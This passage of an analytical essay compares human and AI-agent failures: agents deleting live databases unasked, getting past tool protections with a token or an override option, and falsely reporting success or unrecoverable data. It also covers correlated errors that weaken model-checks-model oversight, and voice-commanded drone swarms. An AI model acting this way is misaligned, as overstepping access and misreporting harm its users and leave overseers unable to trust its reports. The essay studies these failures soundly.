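A practical test is whether the person could have predicted the command's effect from their own request. Someone who asks for sixteen degrees can predict the effect. Grigorev could have predicted it if he had noticed the change of state file, but nothing in Crane's staging task gave any reason to expect the deletion of live data.

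Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, regards agents that run computer systems as control automation, because running a system means taking actions to keep it healthy. He discusses a proposal by Boris Tane that agents should respond to alarms first and call a person only when they can't solve the problem, a service Tane sells. Nobody makes a request here, so the agent has nothing to translate and is closer to an autopilot than to a keyboard.

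Abdelwahab argues that a person running a command knows why they are running it, while an agent works from an interpretation that can drift from the task. GitLab's engineer knew why he was deleting a directory and still deleted the wrong one, so knowing the reason doesn't prevent slips. But knowing it helps a person notice them, as he did within seconds.

An agent that chooses its own steps also has more chances to make an error. Suppose that one step in 1,000 goes badly wrong (an invented rate). If an agent takes 50 steps per request, about 5 percent of requests will go badly wrong. Engineers take many steps too, so a fair comparison would count errors per finished task rather than per command.

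These cases also suggest that a new interface can make an old hazard much easier to run into, even if it adds no new ones. Crane's token had always been able to delete the live database, but he didn't know this. An engineer with a login problem in staging would have been unlikely to look for a token and use it to delete a volume, as the agent did.

### Speed, false reports and recovery

The human and AI cases resemble each other in some respects more than the headlines suggest.

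| Incident | Steps chosen without a person | How the error came to light | False report by the agent | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | None | The engineer noticed within seconds | No agent | 18 hours, with about six hours of data lost |
| Amazon S3 | None | Not explained | No agent | 4 hours 17 minutes |
| Replit | At least the deletion | Lemkin found the damage on returning to work | Yes | Full restore possible, contrary to the agent's claim |
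| DataTalks.Club | Several, though Grigorev saw the last one coming | The site was down | None about the deletion | 24 hours |
| PocketOS | All of them | Crane noticed within ten minutes | None about the deletion | More than 30 hours |

Deletions take about as long whether an engineer or an AI agent runs the command. GitLab lost nearly all its data in the second or two before the engineer reacted, and PocketOS lost its data in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* presents an alleged deletion by Claude Code as a warning about agents, though a delete command typed by a person can run just as fast. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the cause was mishandled junctions, which are folders that lead to another folder.

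An agent saves time mainly by removing the pauses between commands, when an engineer would read the result and think about the next step. Grigorev had such a pause before the last command, and he had used an earlier one to stop the duplicates. At PocketOS, there was no pause between the login problem and the deletion, so no one had a chance to object.

False reports are the clearest difference, but they aren't inevitable. The agents in the two 2026 cases admitted the deletion when asked. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July case in which Claude Opus 5 confused a live system with a test system, then reported that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. Backups restored only part of the data. Opus 5 was much newer than the model behind Replit's agent, so better models evidently hadn't eliminated this confusion.

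Ordinary software can mislead people too. GitLab's staff took the absence of error messages to mean that their backups worked. But a careful engineer can still decide to check when there are no error messages, whereas a direct but wrong answer like the Replit agent's discourages checking.

Recovery depended mostly on backups. GitLab permanently lost data to a typed command, while the data from all three agent deletions in the table was recovered. Luck also played a large part. GitLab would have lost almost a day's work without one engineer's test copy, and Grigorev didn't know that Amazon still had his data.

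### Warnings that an agent can answer

Madden, whose company Prisma makes database tools, blames these failures more on the tools than on the agents. Whenever a database got into a state that Prisma's older software couldn't manage, the software suggested a command that wipes the whole database, and people followed that suggestion long before agents did. Prisma has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a safer product, but the S3 case supports it, since AWS's tool accepted a removal that it should have refused.

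It explains why the deletion was possible, but not why anyone would attempt it. No person had asked for a deletion in the Replit and PocketOS cases.

More importantly, Madden says that when an older tool blocks a dangerous command, its error message often names the option that overrides the block. A person may read the message as a reason to stop, but an agent trying to finish its task may treat it as the next instruction. Madden blames this behavior for the loss of 87 tables after a request to change a single field. The same warning can therefore catch many human errors but few of an agent's, which supports the view that precautions designed for people can miss AI errors.

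Requiring someone to type "DELETE" has a similar weakness, because an agent can type it. Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete, such as one by text message or email. These wouldn't help much unless they named the live database, since Grigorev approved a destructive command that he had misunderstood.

Prisma's newest version removes the wipe command. It also refuses to change a database's structure if the database isn't in the expected state. This check would stop many commands aimed at the wrong database, whoever sent them. But Madden concedes that no tool can restrain an agent that has the database's password and connects to it directly, which is roughly how the agent at PocketOS got past the protections on Railway's website.

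### Counts without denominators

These reports explain how deletions happen, but they can't show whether agents cause them more often than engineers do. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which AI agents did damage without any attacker. We can't tell whether 188 is alarming or reassuring without knowing how many commands agents ran that could have done such damage. The rate would be about one case in 5,300 commands if they ran a million, but one in 5.3 million if they ran a billion.

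In a survey reported by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *AI code causes real world production outages*, four in five organisations had experienced outages as a result of AI code. As with Ontario's count of faulty AI scribes, this doesn't show how often the errors happen. The survey result also concerns code that an AI wrote rather than commands that it ran.

Publicity also distorts the comparison. One reader sarcastically asked Grigorev whether he had also written a blog post after accidentally wiping a server by hand. Few people do, but an agent that deletes something valuable makes news. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* is a recent example, though the word "reportedly" is a reason for caution. GitLab and Amazon also had teams of specialists, while Grigorev and Crane ran much smaller operations, so weak safeguards may have contributed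 as much to Grigorev's and Crane's losses as AI did.

Hosting companies are in a better position to measure the rates. Railway now lets customers undo any deletion within 48 hours, so it could count how many deletions made on its website are reversed and how many sent by agents are. The count would miss errors that nobody noticed within 48 hours and include some deletions that customers reversed only because they changed their minds. Railway would also need a way to tell agents' commands from those of ordinary scripts, because the two look the same when sent with a valid token.

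## When many copies make the same error

If Railway counted reversed deletions, it would learn how often agents make mistakes, but not whether the mistakes happen one at a time or all at once. The difference can matter a great deal with AI because one model may run in a million homes or check the work of another copy of itself. Engineers faced a similar problem long before language models, when they tried to make software safer by having several people write the same program.

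### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program to the same specification without consulting each other. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Suppose each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, the majority will be wrong on about three inputs in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such failures are independent. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to check radar data against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. A program entered the experiment only if it passed 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson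 then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already been tested several million times.

Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the one million tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. Three or more failed together on 704 tests. With independent failures at the same individual rates, that would happen about once in two million tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

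The students were told not to discuss the work, and every common fault the researchers found in their first analysis involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with rounded numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered only one of the two angles at which this happens. This mistake made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and the first program also failed all 37 of those.

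About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder, so different people go wrong in the same places. Alternatively, compilers and tests may catch most of the errors peculiar to one programmer and leave the common misconceptions behind. If so, a check that works well against individual programmers' errors can make the remaining errors more correlated.

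The experiment was controversial enough that Knight and Leveson published *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, in which they accused some supporters of N-version programming of misrepresenting their work. Their original conclusion was fairly narrow. They rejected the assumption that versions fail independently for one small problem, and wrote that several versions might still be more reliable than one, though by less than the theory predicted.

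### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents, which used a total of 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further tests, 27 of those 48 programs never failed, compared with only six of the students' 27. But two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, when 115 would be expected if the programs had failed independently.

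Most of these joint failures seem to come from one fault. Two of the 15 conditions require the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many of the programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is larger than necessary when the points form a long, flat triangle. In each of the three languages, programs failed together on exactly 419 tests, and the worst group of three programs also failed on 419. The published totals fit almost perfectly if 18 of the 48 programs shared this fault. Changing the language evidently didn't prevent the fault, though changing the agent sometimes did, since none of the programs from OpenAI's Codex failed a test. But nobody could have known beforehand which agent to choose.

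Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend voting. They tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But more than half of the 387 comes from one program that failed 10,469 times, which two better programs can easily outvote. Without that program, the average would fall only from about 173 to about 136. Voting protects well against one bad program but poorly against a fault that more than a third of the programs share.

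A broader test gave a similar result. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and discarded solutions that failed basic tests. On average, 88 percent of the remaining solutions were fully correct. Voting among five solutions raised this to 91 percent, a gain 44 percent as large as independent failures would have allowed. When all five solutions came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 percent of the possible gain. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference, and no combination did better than the best model on its own.

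### When two models are both wrong

Two programs can fail on the same input but give different wrong answers. This is safer than both giving the same wrong answer, because disagreement shows that at least one program is wrong, while agreement looks like confirmation.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models' wrong answers match. The first dataset contained the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

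Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

The agreement has persisted in newer models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. Wrong answers from different models coincided up to 3.2 times as often as they would if models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test from October, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right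 on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but voting doesn't identify which one.

Kim and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as models improve, but this is unconfirmed for the models of 2026. Nogueira and colleagues instead found that the strongest models' failures were less like those of other models, apparently because the strongest models avoided simple errors that the weaker ones shared. But they counted failures on the same test as shared even when the outputs differed, and their strongest models date from 2025. Tieman and Markou held accuracy constant to study other influences, so their results don't settle the question either.

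Copies of one model might seem certain to make identical errors, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured the effect with a small Llama model from 2024 and questions about popular misconceptions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. They convert this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

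**Independent equivalents = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)**

Here *N* is the number of copies and *ρ* the correlation. Ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a thousand would be equivalent to no more than 1.43. Mixing different small models lowered the correlation to 0.40. Training models to give answers that people prefer raised it, in one case from 0.56 to 0.80. Copies of a model therefore do not always make the same errors, at least for these models, but asking ten copies is not much better than asking one.

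Asking again helps only with some errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes failures caused by gaps in the training data from failures caused by chance in the training process. If the data include no members of some group, every model trained on them may fail for that group. A speech recogniser trained on too few recordings of an accent has this kind of fault, so training a second one on the same recordings won't help.

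### How much agreement is too much?

All these comparisons depend on what one expects from unrelated models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the usual expectation is too simple because some questions are harder than others.

If two models each get 10 percent of questions wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1 percent. But suppose half the questions are so easy that neither model misses them. Each model must then get 20 percent of the other half wrong. If their errors within that half are independent, both will be wrong on 4 percent of it, or 2 percent of all questions. That is twice the 1 percent, even though the models have no special fault in common.

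Jo and colleagues reanalysed Kim and colleagues' data with a statistical model that also estimates the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

However, this correction can hide a shared fault. The statistical model treats a question as hard when many of the AI models get it wrong, so a blind spot they all share counts as difficulty. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess correlation when they analysed only OpenAI's models, but it appeared once they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They conclude that Kim and colleagues' data can't show whether the models are truly independent or so alike that their similarity can't be detected.

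Tieman and Markou's newer study answers part of this objection. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was, and the pairs still shared more wrong answers than this predicted. But their prediction assumed that a model's error rate was the same on every question, so some of the excess could still be due to some questions being harder than others.

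The objection weakens the claim that AI models are unusually alike. People also find the same things hard, as when the pilots confused the same two levers. The objection is less reassuring to someone who relies on one model to check another. Knight and Leveson wrote that the reason programs fail on the same input doesn't matter in operation. If both models get a command wrong because it is hard to understand, the machine still carries out the wrong command.

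The remedy depends on why the copies make the same error. A second company's model may catch an error that comes from the first company's training data. If the request is too vague for any model, adding models won't help, and the assistant needs to ask the speaker what they meant.

### A million devices and one phrase

Suppose a million devices each hear a certain phrase once a day and mishandle it with a probability of 0.001. The expected number of failures is 1,000 a day, whether or not the errors are correlated. If the errors are independent, there will be between 900 and 1,100 failures on nearly every day, and probably about 1,110 on the worst day in ten years. If the errors are fully shared, all million devices will fail together on about one day in 1,000, or once every 2.7 years, and none will fail on the other days.

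Most real cases lie between these extremes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much the share of correct answers varies in a group of AI agents. Applied to the number of failures in a day, it becomes:

**Standard deviation = √( N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) )**

The standard deviation measures how far a day's total typically is from the average, and *p* is each device's chance of failure. With a million devices, even a tiny correlation has a large effect because it applies to so many pairs.

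| Correlation between two devices | Average failures a day | Standard deviation | Expected harm if it grows with the number of failures | Expected harm if it grows with the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 32 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 3,161 | 1 | 11 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 31,607 | 1 | 999 |

The last two columns show harm relative to the independent case. If each failure does the same harm regardless of whether other devices fail, the expected total harm is the number of devices times *p* times the harm of one failure. Correlation doesn't affect that product, so for cold bedrooms it changes little except how much the total varies.

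Correlation raises expected harm when each additional failure does more damage than the last. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, expected harm is proportional to the square of the average number of failures plus the square of the standard deviation, so a wider spread raises expected harm. Cars without headlights may roughly follow this pattern. One unlit car is dangerous, but two can also meet each other, and the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of unlit cars. Similarly, emergency services can handle a few extra crashes on an ordinary night but not hundreds at once.

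Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of failures. If a million thermostats fail together, the manufacturer will probably hear about it within the hour and switch off the faulty feature. A thousand scattered failures a day might go on for months. Correlated errors could then do less harm in total, even though their worst day is much worse.

A shared fault doesn't necessarily make devices fail on the same day. If every copy of a model misunderstands one phrase, and about 1,000 households use that phrase each day for their own reasons, there will be about 1,000 failures every day. The failures bunch together only if the devices also have a common trigger, such as a faulty update or, as with the broadcasts of 2017, a voice on television.

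### When the checker shares the fault

Correlation is more consistently harmful when one model checks another, because the checker catches fewer errors. Suppose a model gets one command in 100 wrong, and a second model with the same error rate reviews each command before the machine carries it out. If their errors are independent, both fail on one command in 10,000, and the checker catches 99 percent of the first model's errors.

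Now suppose that a fraction *c* of each model's errors comes from a cause that makes both fail, while the rest are independent. The chance that both fail is then approximately:

**Joint failure = c × p + ((1 − c) × p)²**

With *c* at 10 percent and *p* at 1 percent, the shared part contributes 10 failures in 10,000 commands and the independent part 0.8, about 11 in total. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model of the same form for nine voting AI agents, with a hidden state in which they become wrong together.

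| Share of errors with a common cause | Commands on which both fail, per 10,000 | Errors that the checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 99% |
| 1% | 2 | 98% |
| 10% | 11 | 89% |
| 50% | 50 | 50% |
| 100% | 100 | 0% |

A common cause behind only 1 percent of the errors doubles the number that get through. It also reduces the benefit of using better models. If both models' error rates halve, joint failures fall to a quarter when the errors are independent. When 10 percent of the errors have a common cause, joint failures fall only from about 11 to 5 in 10,000.

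The true share for AI interfaces is unknown. The 10 percent in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.1. Begin and colleagues measured much higher correlations, 0.40 for different models and 0.70 for copies of one model. At 0.40, both would fail on about 41 commands in 10,000, and at 0.70, on about 70. These are probably overestimates for ordinary commands, because the correlations were measured on questions about popular misconceptions, which invite the same wrong answer. But they suggest that a second copy of the same model could be a very weak check.

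Kim and colleagues saw the effect when they had one model mark other models' answers. Each judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. A checker also has to object when it notices a problem. Tieman and Markou cite a 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face in which hundreds of AI agents worked together on unauthorised, harmful activity and very few refused.

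In a voice interface, the models may also share their input. If the recogniser drops the word "reading" from "turn off the reading light", a second language model that reads the same transcript cannot detect the omission and could approve the command, even if it comes from another company and has entirely different training. To catch the error, it would need the original audio or information from outside the conversation, such as the car's speed, which a headlight interlock uses.

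Some older systems made good use of programs whose errors weren't fully independent by responding safely when the programs disagreed. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. This worked without determining which program was right, but if both made the same error, the signals stayed green. Similarly, an assistant could ask the speaker to clarify whenever two models disagree about a command. That would catch many errors that only one model makes, but the speaker would have to answer more questions.

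Testing can show whether two models fail together on 1 or 11 of every 10,000 commands, but it becomes impractical when errors are very rare. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments can't establish independence at the failure rates that life-critical software requires. For example, if two systems each fail once in a million commands and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in a trillion. If 10 percent of each system's failures have a cause that makes both fail, they would fail together about once in ten million commands, or 100,000 times as often. Nobody could run enough tests to confirm the one-in-a-trillion rate, so engineers who claim it must assume independence, which Knight and Leveson's experiment gives good reason to doubt.

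### Found once, fixed everywhere

A shared fault is easier to find than a million separate ones. Suppose a model misunderstands one command in a million, and a household gives 20 commands a day. That household would wait an average of 137 years to see the error. A manufacturer with a million such households could learn from about 20 cases a day if people noticed and reported them or the devices kept suitable logs.

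The manufacturer can then repair every device with one update, as Lynk & Co did with its headlight control. People's habits are much harder to change. A driver who learns from pressing the wrong button doesn't teach other drivers, and redesigning the button means altering every car that has it. The agent-written programs are somewhere in between. If 18 companies each used one of the 18 programs that apparently shared the circle fault, they would all have to find and fix it separately.

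This is a reason not to give every household a different model just to avoid correlated errors. Variety would make the worst day less severe, but each model would have its own faults, and each fault would affect fewer people and take longer to find. For heating and lamps, one well-tested model is probably the better choice. Variety is more useful where simultaneous failures do disproportionate harm, or where one model checks another. Tieman and Markou found a modest benefit even among existing models. Groups of five chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate groups.

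A company can keep one model and still limit how many devices fail at once by releasing updates gradually. If it first updates 1 percent of a million devices, a fault in the update can make at most 10,000 fail together. This works best for obvious faults. Those 10,000 households would give a total of 200,000 commands a day, so an error that occurs once in a million commands would appear about once every five days. A one-day trial would probably miss it, and a week-long trial would miss it about one time in four.

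## Spoken orders to drone swarms

If one person commands many machines, a single sentence can also make them go wrong together, even without a faulty update. On 13 January 2026, the Pentagon opened a contest with up to $100 million in prizes for software that would let one person command a fleet of drones. The Defense Innovation Unit's announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), describes an "orchestrator" that turns a commander's voice, text or touch into instructions for machines.

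### The contest and its entrants

Each drone now needs at least one trained operator for all but the most basic tasks, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026). Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026) explains that commanders can't spare that many people. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads one of the units organising the challenge, wants troops to give orders in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors".

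Entries must be software that works with existing air, land and sea vehicles and stays within limits the operator sets. NextGenDefense adds that the software must keep working without GPS, communications or cloud computing. It must also show operators how much contact they actually have with the drones, in the guidance's words "preventing false assumptions of control". Breaking Defense gives sample orders, such as "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left".

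Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had partnered with two defence companies selected for the contest. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* names one of them, Applied Intuition, and lists SpaceX and xAI, which had just announced their merger. Google's proposal was also successful, but the company withdrew on 11 February. Its withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

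The organisers planned five phases over six months, beginning with software and ending with live demonstrations. DroneDJ (2026) quotes the Pentagon describing later phases as "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". The latest announcement, from 19 November, says the program has advanced and will reduce operators' workload, but it names no winner and gives no error rates. The Pentagon will publish the results when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

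### What "translation only" leaves open

Two unnamed sources told Bloomberg that OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or hold targeting authority. This is the strongest practical version of the view that a voice interface adds no new power, because the sources describe a deliberate limit on the language model's role. The limit doesn't apply to every entry. The Decoder reports that SpaceX and xAI are working together on the whole project, although several defence officials wanted to confine generative AI to translation.

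If the account is accurate, OpenAI's model gives the drones no new capabilities, so the list of possible wrong actions stays the same. Expected harm also depends on how often each wrong action happens, how often somebody catches it, and how much harm the uncaught ones do. The account doesn't settle any of these.

The frequency depends partly on how much the translator has to fill in. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an order to send two drones to a collapsed building to look for survivors while a third relays communications, and lists what an operator would have to specify by hand. The last column below is inferred from the wording of the order.

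| Specified by hand | Given in the spoken order | Left to the software |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of the building | A red roof, in area B | Which building, if two fit |
| A route around obstacles for each drone | Nothing | Both routes |
| Sensor settings | Check for signs of life | Which sensor to use |
| Position and height of the relay drone | High altitude | The exact place and height |

The military examples also leave out details. "Echelon left" puts each vehicle behind and to the left of the one ahead, but doesn't set the spacing, height or speed. Another sample order tells the drones to wait "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Someone or something must decide what counts as a threat, and the order doesn't say what the drones should do if one crosses the line.

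A separate planning program could fill these gaps, so a language model that only translates orders wouldn't have to choose the routes. Bloomberg didn't report how the work is divided between the two programs. The division matters less to the commander than whether the finished plan matches the order. Some choices also have to be made during translation, because no route to "the red-roofed building" can be planned until the language model has identified which building that is.

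A translator with no authority to choose targets can still write down the wrong one. The drones would then receive a target the commander had not approved. No public report describes such an error in a contest entry, but it is possible because the drones receive the translator's output rather than the commander's own words.

A translator can ask about missing information, but language models don't always do so. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tested AI agents on ordinary computer tasks, describes several that acted on ambiguous verbs without asking what the person meant. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash went ahead even though the instruction broke off in a way that suggested something was missing. Some models made the opposite error and delayed harmless tasks with unnecessary questions.

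### How often the translation is wrong

*Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that comes close to a pure translator. A speech recogniser transcribes the order, and a small language model picks one of 13 actions and one of nine targets (five single drones, three teams and "all drones"). Ordinary software would then plan the flights.

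The researchers used synthetic voices with 11 accents, with and without background noise. In one version of the system, they told the language model to correct words that sounded like a valid command, so that "drone too" became "drone two".

| Audio and correction | Right action | Right target | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no correction | 84.8% | 57.4% | 50.6% |
| Clean, with correction | 91.5% | 75.4% | 70.5% |
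| Noisy, no correction | 76.0% | 51.3% | 42.5% |
| Noisy, with correction | 84.6% | 70.4% | 62.9% |

Even with correction and clean audio, the system got nearly three orders in ten wrong. It chose the wrong target almost three times as often as the wrong action, much like the service agents that usually called the right function but filled in wrong values. A finished product would probably make fewer errors. Some of the synthetic speech was hard even for people to understand, the researchers deliberately left the target out of about 15 percent of orders, and a larger model would probably do better.

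Most of the reported errors are misrecognitions, such as "Drone four, zoom" becoming "Drone person". But the model also confused "abort" with "suspend" when an order used everyday words such as "halt". In this system, "suspend" makes a drone hover, while "abort" ends its mission and makes it return or land. Both are sensible readings of "halt", so a better microphone wouldn't prevent this confusion.

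*LMPVC and Policy Bank* (2025) reports a similar confusion in a test of voice control for an industrial robot. The system completed 39 of 50 commands and often failed to distinguish "back" meaning backwards from "back" meaning a return to something mentioned earlier.

Results are much better with written requests and more capable models. In *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) had 11 models fly a simulated drone by calling functions such as "take off". One paragraph of plain English described each mission. Eight models had pass rates of at least 90 percent on six routine missions with one common autopilot program, and seven did with another. These rates are slightly inflated because the researchers repeated some failed trials after fixing faults in their own software.

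The models were much worse at timing. One mission asked the drone to hover for about ten seconds before landing. The hover was within two seconds of that in only 26 of 110 trials, and it lasted less than eight seconds in 53. When Ramos Silva and Burke counted the hover time, the number of models that passed 90 percent fell from eight to one and from seven to three. A language model has no clock, so it can let time pass only by calling another function. An operator who enters "10" in a ground station avoids this problem because ordinary software does the timing.

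The contest's requirement to work without the cloud may make translation less accurate. Ramos Silva and Burke also tried three small models on a laptop, and each passed only one or two of eight missions. A military vehicle could carry a more powerful computer, but these results suggest that scores from large cloud models won't apply to a drone team that has lost its connection.

None of these studies compared how many wrong actions resulted when people gave the same orders by voice and through an ordinary ground station. People using a ground station can also click on drone five when they mean drone four, and we don't know how often they do. The experiments therefore show that translation introduces errors, but not whether it introduces more than it prevents.

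### One order, twenty drones

Suppose an operator has to send 20 drones to search a valley, and one instruction in 100 is wrong (an invented rate). The operator enters a separate instruction for each drone when working by hand, but can direct all 20 with a single spoken order.

| How the operator gives the order | Missions with any drone wrong | Average number of drones wrong | Missions with all 20 wrong |
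|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, one drone at a time | 18% | 0.2 | Practically none |
| One spoken order | 1% | 0.2 | 1% |

On average, the same number of drones go astray with either method, but far fewer missions contain an error when the operator uses voice. If each stray drone does the same harm regardless of the others, the two methods are equally risky. But if harm grows with the square of the number of stray drones, spoken orders cause about 17 times as much expected harm as the other method. Harm could plausibly grow this way in a search, where neighbouring drones may partly cover the gap left by one stray drone, but if 20 drones go to the wrong valley, none are left to search the right one.

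Shared errors also have advantages. If 20 drones all fly the same distance too far east, they keep their spacing, whereas a drone that turns alone may cross the others' paths. An operator is also much more likely to notice a whole swarm leaving in the wrong direction than one drone out of 20.

This difference comes from commanding a group, which doesn't require voice. A "select all" button on a ground station can also command every drone at once, and the Amazon engineer removed far too many servers with a typed command. A translator adds the chance that an order meant for one drone reaches all of them. In Ameri and colleagues' system, "all drones" is a possible value for the target, like "drone four", and they don't report how often the model chose it by mistake. An interlock could hold any order that affects more than a few vehicles until the operator approves the number of vehicles.

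### How long the operator has to catch an error

An operator can correct a wrong order only while the drones are still in contact and the harm hasn't happened. In Ramos Silva and Burke's tests, a language model typically took 0.6 to 3.1 seconds to respond, but its response time had no upper limit. A drone flying at 10 metres a second, the top speed in Ji and colleagues' simulation, travels 6 to 31 metres in that typical response time. A spoken correction also takes time to say and transcribe.

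For this reason, Ramos Silva and Burke argue that an emergency stop should not go through the language model. When they flew real drones in netted cages, a safety pilot held a radio switch that could cut the motors directly. The driver whose headlights went out had no such control within easy reach.

If contact is lost altogether for four minutes, a drone at the same speed could fly 2.4 kilometres on a misunderstood order. Voice doesn't cause the lost contact, since jamming would also cut off an operator with a manual ground station. But the more an order leaves to the software, the more the drones may do before anyone can check it. In a Pentagon experiment shortly before the contest opened, one person designated the targets and left the details to the software. Breaking Defense reports that three drones then struck three simulated tanks almost simultaneously, within seconds. With strikes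 that fast, any check on the translation would have to come before the attack.

False reports make errors harder to catch even when the connection works. Across all of Ramos Silva and Burke's tests, 124 flights failed, and the model reported 62 of them as successes. The model itself introduced the false claim in 34 of these reports. The other 28 came from messages in the researchers' software, most often the word "success" when the autopilot had accepted a command but the drone hadn't moved yet. An operator at an ordinary ground station could misread that message too, but would probably also have a map showing the drone's position.

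Interlocks worked better. One mission was an order to fly 50 kilometres away, outside the permitted area. The model declined in 48 of 110 trials. In the other 62 it gave the command, and a *geofence*, a boundary that the software doesn't let the drone cross, blocked it every time. *CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) adds another fixed rule, under which the software checks each generated plan against a list of permitted actions. Neither rule would stop a permitted action by the wrong drone inside the permitted area, which Ameri and colleagues' figures suggest is the most common error.

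### What a confirmation step adds

Ji and colleagues measured the effect of having a person approve the plan first. Ten operators each tried four methods in ten simulated disasters. In each, three drones had to map the area, find survivors and relay communications. Any collision, lost link or entry into a strong-wind zone counted as failure.

| Method | Missions that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|
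| Operator writes the program by hand | 87% | 1,295 s |
| Language model without special instructions | 11% | 393 s |
| Full system, no approval | 62% | 387 s |
| Full system, operator approves or corrects the plan | 94% | 463 s |

Approval cut the language model's failures from 38 to 6 per 100 missions and added only 76 seconds. Without approval, the model failed almost three times as often as people working by hand. It failed in seven fewer missions per 100 than they did once approval was added, but that difference could be due to chance.

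Some of this improvement came from operators knowing things the model didn't, rather than from catching bad translations. Half of the 38 failures happened because a drone met a wind zone that had appeared after take-off, which operators could know about, for instance from a weather alert. If approval had prevented every other failure but none of these, the system would have succeeded in only 81 percent of missions, fewer than by hand. The experiment is good evidence for keeping a person involved, but it doesn't measure what share of misunderstood orders a person would catch.

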